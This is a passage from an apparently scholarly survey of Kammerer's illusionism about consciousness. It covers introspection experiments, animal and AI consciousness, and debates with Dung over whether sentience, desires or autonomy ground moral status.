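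One result looks better for Block. Thirty-nine participants estimated that they had seen an average of 5.3 letters in detail, about one more than they could name. But most of those who reported extra letters said they had read and memorised them, then forgotten them. If so, they had access to the letters, though only briefly.

For a second study with twenty-nine people, Cova and colleagues adapted an experiment by Rogier Landman. Participants saw a circle of eight or twelve rectangles, then a blank screen, then the circle again, and had to say whether a rectangle had turned. An arrow marked the rectangle that might have turned, and appeared with the first circle, during the blank or with the second circle. To estimate how many rectangles a participant could compare, the researchers used Landman's formula, *N*(*h* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), which corrects for guessing. *N* is the number of rectangles,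 *h* is how often the participant notices a real change, and *f* is how often she reports a change that didn't happen.

With eight rectangles, the estimate was 3.9 when the arrow came last and 5.8 when it came during the blank. With twelve, the estimates were 4.4 and 6.6. So some information about the extra rectangles had outlasted the picture, as in Sperling's experiment. But the timing of the arrow did not significantly affect what people said they had seen. On average, they reported seeing between four and five rectangles in detail, and said they had seen all of them in detail in only 2 to 15% of trials.

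Block could reply that the participants were wrong about their experience, or that they had forgotten part of it before anyone asked. Cova and colleagues accept that their results don't refute the overflow hypothesis. They assume only that participants were honest about what they thought they saw, because Block had argued that his view fits what people say. If he now sets those reports aside, he needs to give the kind of explanation he demanded from his opponents. This part of their case seems right, although a defender of overflow could look for other support, for example in reports from people trained in introspection.

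A few participants did consistently describe what Block describes. Cova and colleagues suggest that people's experiences may really differ, but that people may also interpret the word "see" differently or introspect by different processes. Kammerer and Frankish later proposed using the same method across cultures and languages. If groups do equally well at a visual task but describe their experience differently, that would be some evidence that they introspect differently.

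### Animals and machines if illusionism is true

Researchers who study animal consciousness usually want to know which animals have it. For an illusionist, the answer seems to be that none do, and neither do humans. *A science of chimeras?*, which Kammerer co-wrote and PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Philosophical Psychology*, argues that the field can continue if researchers instead study which beings have quasi-phenomenal states.

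It is less clear what would count as finding a quasi-phenomenal state. Suppose a fish has a state that works much like human pain but has no introspection at all. If a quasi-phenomenal state must be one the animal itself misrepresents as phenomenal, the fish has none, and researchers would have to study introspection first. If it only has to resemble the states that humans misrepresent, the fish may well have some, and researchers can go on studying injury, avoidance and learning much as before.

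Some evidence about animal introspection comes from betting experiments, in which researchers penalize wrong bets and see whether an animal declines to bet when it is likely to be wrong. They have tried this with apes, monkeys, dolphins, rats and pigeons, among others. Kammerer and Frankish point out that it remains disputed whether the animals represent their own uncertainty or only respond to how hard the task is. Chimpanzees can represent what others see and know, though the evidence that they can represent false beliefs is more limited. If they apply the same abilities to themselves, they might represent seeing as a relation to an object without any idea that seeing could be mistaken. Kammerer and Frankish leave open whether chimpanzees represent any of their states as phenomenal.

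The shift also affects the question of whether a country could be conscious. In 2015 Kammerer replied to Schwitzgebel, who had argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel claimed that most plausible forms of materialism make some degree of complex organisation and behaviour sufficient for consciousness, and that the country may have enough of both. Kammerer answered that a materialist can deny the conclusion. As an illusionist he can deny it at once, but on the stricter reading he would still have to ask whether the United States represents its own internal states, and whether it misrepresents any of them as feelings. A census or a budget report might count as representing the country's states, but neither describes them as feelings.

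## Value and moral status if consciousness is an illusion

### Is pain bad if it doesn't feel like anything?

Most people think a toothache is bad because of how it feels. Illusionists say it doesn't feel like anything, so they have to explain what, if anything, is bad about it. The philosopher Galen Strawson wrote that if Daniel Dennett, a prominent illusionist, was right, then no one had ever really suffered. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), Kammerer says illusionists should state which consequences like this they accept, though he doesn't think the consequences would show that illusionism is false.

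Kammerer separates two claims about feelings and value. Phenomenal Value is the claim that some familiar feelings, such as pain, are good or bad in themselves, or would be if they existed. Exclusive Phenomenal Value adds that nothing else is good or bad in itself. Illusionists can accept either claim, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening.

In support of Phenomenal Value, Kammerer imagines a man named Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no effect on his later behaviour. It still seems very bad that this happens to him, and bad because of what he feels. To support the stronger claim, Kammerer considers a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. Illusionists believe that we live in such a world. Many people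 would say that it has no value, though Kammerer admits that his own intuitions about it are unclear.

They have three options:

- They can accept both claims. Then nothing in the world has value, because the only things that could have had it don't exist. Kammerer doesn't assume that this nihilism is false, but he leaves it aside because philosophers have long debated it on other grounds.
- They can accept that felt pain would be bad in itself, but hold that other things can be bad too. He calls this the moderate option.
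- They can deny that felt pain would be bad because of how it feels. This is the conservative option, which makes it easier to keep our ordinary judgments about what is good and bad.

On the moderate option, pain is very probably less bad than we think. If felt pain would be bad because of the feeling, then pain without the feeling should be less bad, unless something else always made up the difference exactly. Kammerer thinks that would be an "amazing coincidence". Torture and factory farming might then be less bad than most people suppose. Someone who thought that only pleasure, pain and similar states had value could scale them all down together and keep every comparison between them, but for someone who also valued beauty, pain would become less important relative to beauty.

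Illusionists who choose this option also need a reason to think that pain is bad, and they can't simply trust introspection. Kammerer's "most promising lead" is that being in pain includes wanting it to stop, and that it is bad for this desire to go unsatisfied. He imagines a physical duplicate of Piotr who feels nothing. Every night the duplicate judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to end, and Kammerer thinks some of us would empathize with him. But unconscious pain may also involve a frustrated desire, which would make it harder to explain why we care so much about conscious pain and so little about unconscious pain.

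A conservative illusionist would say that Piotr's case always bothered us because his desire was frustrated, since pain doesn't seem bad for a masochist who enjoys it and wants it to continue. Kammerer tests this with a third man, Andrei, whose nights are physically and functionally the same as Piotr's but who feels only bliss. If a desire can be frustrated no matter what it feels like, Andrei's nights are just as bad as Piotr's. Kammerer finds this intuitively impossible to accept. He suspects that when people agree that pain is bad because we want it to stop, they have a felt desire in mind.

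Kammerer argues that the most plausible answers probably require us to change some of our beliefs about value. A note in a later article suggests that he leans towards the moderate option. In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), he says that we know from our concept of pain alone that felt pain would be bad, although there isn't any, and he also looks for value elsewhere.

### The case against sentientism

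Sentientism is the view that a being matters morally for its own sake only if it is sentient, meaning it can have phenomenally conscious states. Kammerer argues against this view and against the weaker idea that sentience gives a being a far higher moral status than anything else could.

Kammerer gives the example of a patient under anaesthesia. Her brain may still enter states much like pain during the operation, but if we are convinced that she feels nothing, we don't do much to prevent them. We make a similar distinction between creatures, which is why people think it matters so much whether lobsters feel pain. Kammerer says that we use sentience as a "magic bullet", since we expect it to settle who matters, and as a "black box", because we don't know what it is or why it should settle this. We replace the question of who matters with a factual question that sounds easier, but we disagree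 about that question just as much.

Kammerer assumes physicalism here without defending it. He thinks physicalists must be either strong or weak illusionists, because consciousness doesn't seem physical. If strong illusionists are right, consciousness can't give the patient or anyone else moral status, because it doesn't exist. If weak illusionists are right, consciousness exists, but Kammerer gives two arguments against basing moral status on it.

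The argument from indeterminacy is about what the word "consciousness" refers to. According to weak illusionists, nothing exactly fits our introspective picture of a toothache, so the word must refer to whatever real process best matches our introspective judgments. Suppose this process is the broadcasting of information to many parts of the brain at once. Other species have processes that resemble ours in some respects and differ in others. We can't say whether a fish's version is similar enough to count as consciousness, and the fish presumably has no introspective concept of experience that we could consult. We also can't say whether consciousness is the broadcasting itself or the particular activity of neurons that carries it out in humans, since in us the two always occur together.

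Kammerer argues that someone could know every fact about human brains and fish brains and still have to decide how to use the word, so the problem isn't ignorance. If sentience determined moral status, a decision about a word would determine how we ought to treat the fish, which seems arbitrary. He grants that some philosophers who deny objective moral facts might accept this. He also considers integrated information theory, which assigns everything a definite degree of consciousness. The theory avoids the problem, but it implies that some very simple physical networks are more conscious than a human being, which makes consciousness seem an unlikely basis for moral status.

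The argument from justification would apply even without this indeterminacy. Suppose scientists identified the exact process that stops under anaesthesia, and every animal either clearly had it or clearly lacked it. We would still need a reason to think that this process matters more than the ones that continue during the operation. We thought introspection gave us one, because we only have to pay attention to a pain to be certain that it is bad. But if introspection misrepresents pain, we can't be so confident that it is right about the badness.

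Kammerer says that this removes or greatly weakens our justification for thinking that pain is bad, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. The belief is then at best on a par with other moral impressions. He notes that most Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically bad in slavery, and that Kant thought masturbation was very bad. These examples overstate his point, because those beliefs did not survive criticism, whereas people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics still agree that pain is bad.

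A strong illusionist might say that quasi-phenomenal states, which we mistake for feelings, matter instead. The anaesthetised patient presumably lacks them. Kammerer replies that these are the same processes that weak illusionists call conscious, so it is just as unclear whether a fish's states are similar enough to count. Nor does misrepresenting a state as awful give us a reason to think that it is awful. So researchers could find out which animals have quasi-phenomenal states and still not know which animals matter.

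Kammerer compares sentience with the will of God, which many people have treated as the source of moral duties while disagreeing about what God wants. Someone who believes only in the natural world can say that God doesn't exist, or that "God" refers to something natural, such as the universe or the aliens who run the simulation we live in. In the second case, the old reasons for obedience, such as God's perfect goodness, no longer apply, and the wishes of aliens couldn't make an action right. The comparison is imperfect because an illusionist with a toothache would still want it to stop, whereas someone who learned that God was an alien could stop caring about his wishes.

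### Desires as an alternative

Kammerer tentatively suggests building ethics on desires, which he thinks we can define by what they do, without saying how they feel. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes very intensely, and the pain continues. He thinks this definition would let researchers find out what an animal wants by ordinary methods. The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins already recommends a similar approach until we understand consciousness better, and Kammerer would adopt it permanently. He mentions a Kantian ethics based on reasons as another possibility.

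He also warns against making desire the new single test of moral status. On some views even a bacterium desires things in the most basic way, since it registers some conditions as better for it than others. Humans can want something to flourish in its own way and also want to go on wanting this, which comes close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "caring". There are many kinds and degrees of desire in between, and Kammerer thinks these differences matter morally. If we only divided creatures into those that have desires and those that don't, we would ignore most of what scientists might discover about them.

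Peter Carruthers, another philosopher who rejects sentience as a basis for animal ethics, thinks that people who care about animals can go on as before. Kammerer disagrees, arguing that we cared about an animal's pain partly because we thought we knew from our own pain how bad it was. He suspects that ideas about value have developed like ideas about colour. People first thought that redness was in the tomato, and when physics ruled that out, they decided it was in the experience of seeing the tomato. They may also have first thought that a cold drink was good in itself and later decided that the goodness was in the pleasure of drinking it. If physicalism rules out both colour and value as we find them in experience, we may have to revise our concept of value.

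### Dung's defence of sentientism

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen–Nürnberg, replies to both arguments in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024). He defends the claim that some conscious states matter because of how they feel. This is weaker than sentientism as defined above, since it allows that other things may matter as well. He thinks this claim explains much of ordinary morality, including why we anaesthetise patients.

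Dung objects that the argument from indeterminacy assumes a particular kind of physicalism, on which our ordinary concept of consciousness contains little true information about it. Other physicalists hold that we already think of consciousness partly in terms of what it does. For example, we expect people to be able to say what they are conscious of, and we doubt that a machine that merely looked up its responses in a table would be conscious. Such beliefs could help determine what the word refers to, much as people could identify water as a clear, odourless liquid before they knew that it was H₂O. There would then be a fact, in most cases, about whether an animal was conscious.

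A few borderline cases would remain, but Dung thinks morality has these anyway. Suppose someone ought to give $10 a month to charity but is not obliged to give a million. One extra cent can hardly remove the obligation, so there must be amounts in between for which there is no fact about whether she ought to give them.

Kammerer is unlikely to adopt the other kind of physicalism, because he thinks introspection represents a toothache as something that no brain state could be. Dung doesn't try to refute this claim, but argues that we should prefer the other kind because it lets us keep the belief that consciousness matters, which nearly all ethicists share. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories if the belief is secure, but the argument from justification is meant to show that it isn't.

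Dung's reply to that argument is therefore the more important one. He says that introspection can mislead us about some things and be reliable about others. Physicalists think it misleads us when a toothache seems non-physical, yet they agree that people generally know when they have one. The belief that a toothache is bad seems reliable too, since a physical state can be bad. Dung thinks that when we judge a pain to be bad, we mean roughly "whatever this is, this is really bad", and we can be right about that without knowing what "this" is.

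Kammerer had considered a similar reply in a note to the 2022 article. He wrote that if we observed the badness of pain directly, we could hope introspection was right about it, although we would need some reason to think so. But he believes we infer the badness from our concept of pain, which is why we can be sure that a kind of pain we have never had would be bad. If no brain state fits the concept, we learn nothing about any brain state from the inference. This is a good answer for pains we only imagine, but it is less convincing for a toothache someone has now, because she doesn't seem to infer anything when she judges that it is bad.

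In *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024), Kammerer answered that Dung's defence has three flaws. Even if Kammerer is right about all three, he still needs to show that desires would be a better basis for ethics.

### Desires, AI and "analytical drift"

Dung points out that any physicalist theory of moral status will have borderline cases, including one based on preferences. It may be indeterminate whether a bacterium swimming towards sugar wants the sugar. Kammerer said in 2022 that if we define desire by its function, there is always a fact about who has desires. This is too strong, because a functional definition can be vague about, for example, how flexible the bacterium's swimming must be to count as wanting the sugar.

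This problem is less serious for Kammerer than it looks. He already thinks that desires come in degrees, and a bacterium's would count for very little. His objection to consciousness also goes beyond vagueness, because nothing settles whether the word refers to a function or to the neurons that perform it. If we define desire by its function, a robot with anything that performed that function would have desires. A sentientist could say that consciousness comes in degrees too, but this wouldn't tell us whether a robot could have any.

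Desires do much worse against the argument from justification. We probably think unsatisfied desires are bad partly because we know how it feels to be hungry or to miss someone. Kammerer wants a concept of desire that leaves these feelings out, so that doubts about introspection can't affect our reasons for valuing desires. But it isn't clear how many reasons would remain. In 2022 he offers one, that when a creature wants something, the thing starts to matter to it. Andrei's case shows why this may not be enough. In the functional sense, Andrei wants his nights to end as much as Piotr does, but in 2019 Kammerer could not accept that the two men's nights were equally bad.

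The question has become practical because AI systems might want things without feeling anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys philosophers who think AI systems could have well-being or moral standing without consciousness. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) adds that physicalism may make consciousness seem less important, as Kammerer had argued. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which assumes sentientism, cites his 2022 article for the opposite view, that moral status has little or nothing to do with consciousness.

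Kammerer has since criticised some of these positions himself. In the abstract of a paper on AI, listed on PhilPeople, he argues that there are serious problems with views on which agency or desires would be enough to make an AI morally significant even without consciousness, and that these views "should probably be ruled out". He attributes them to a mistake "we" made in formulating them, through a process he calls "analytical drift". By this he may mean something like his 2019 worry that philosophers start with desires as people feel them, replace them with a functional definition, and still assume that desires defined this way matter just as much.

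This makes it hard to keep the 2022 proposal in its simplest form. If an animal's frustrated desire is bad whatever it feels like, an AI's frustrated desire of the same kind should matter too. Kammerer could say that desires matter only together with something else, which animals have and AI systems lack. He would then have to say what it is, and it couldn't be phenomenal consciousness, because he doesn't think animals have that either. He could also give up on desires and look for another basis for moral status.

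None of this makes Kammerer a sentientist. He can deny that desires are enough for moral status without holding that consciousness is required, and his two arguments against sentience don't depend on desires being a good replacement for it. If he combined sentientism with illusionism, he would have to conclude that no one has moral status, including humans, which is close to the nihilism he left aside in 2019. The moderate option avoids that conclusion only if something other than feeling has value, and desires were his main candidate.

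Another candidate is autonomy. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that an autonomous being could have moral standing even if it had no well-being, meaning that nothing could be good or bad for it. He notes that on some plausible views autonomy requires phenomenal consciousness, in which case illusionists couldn't appeal to autonomy. In *House of Mirrors*, Kammerer asks what illusionism means for both well-being and moral status. Autonomy could at most help with moral status, so he would still need to explain how a toothache can make someone's life worse.
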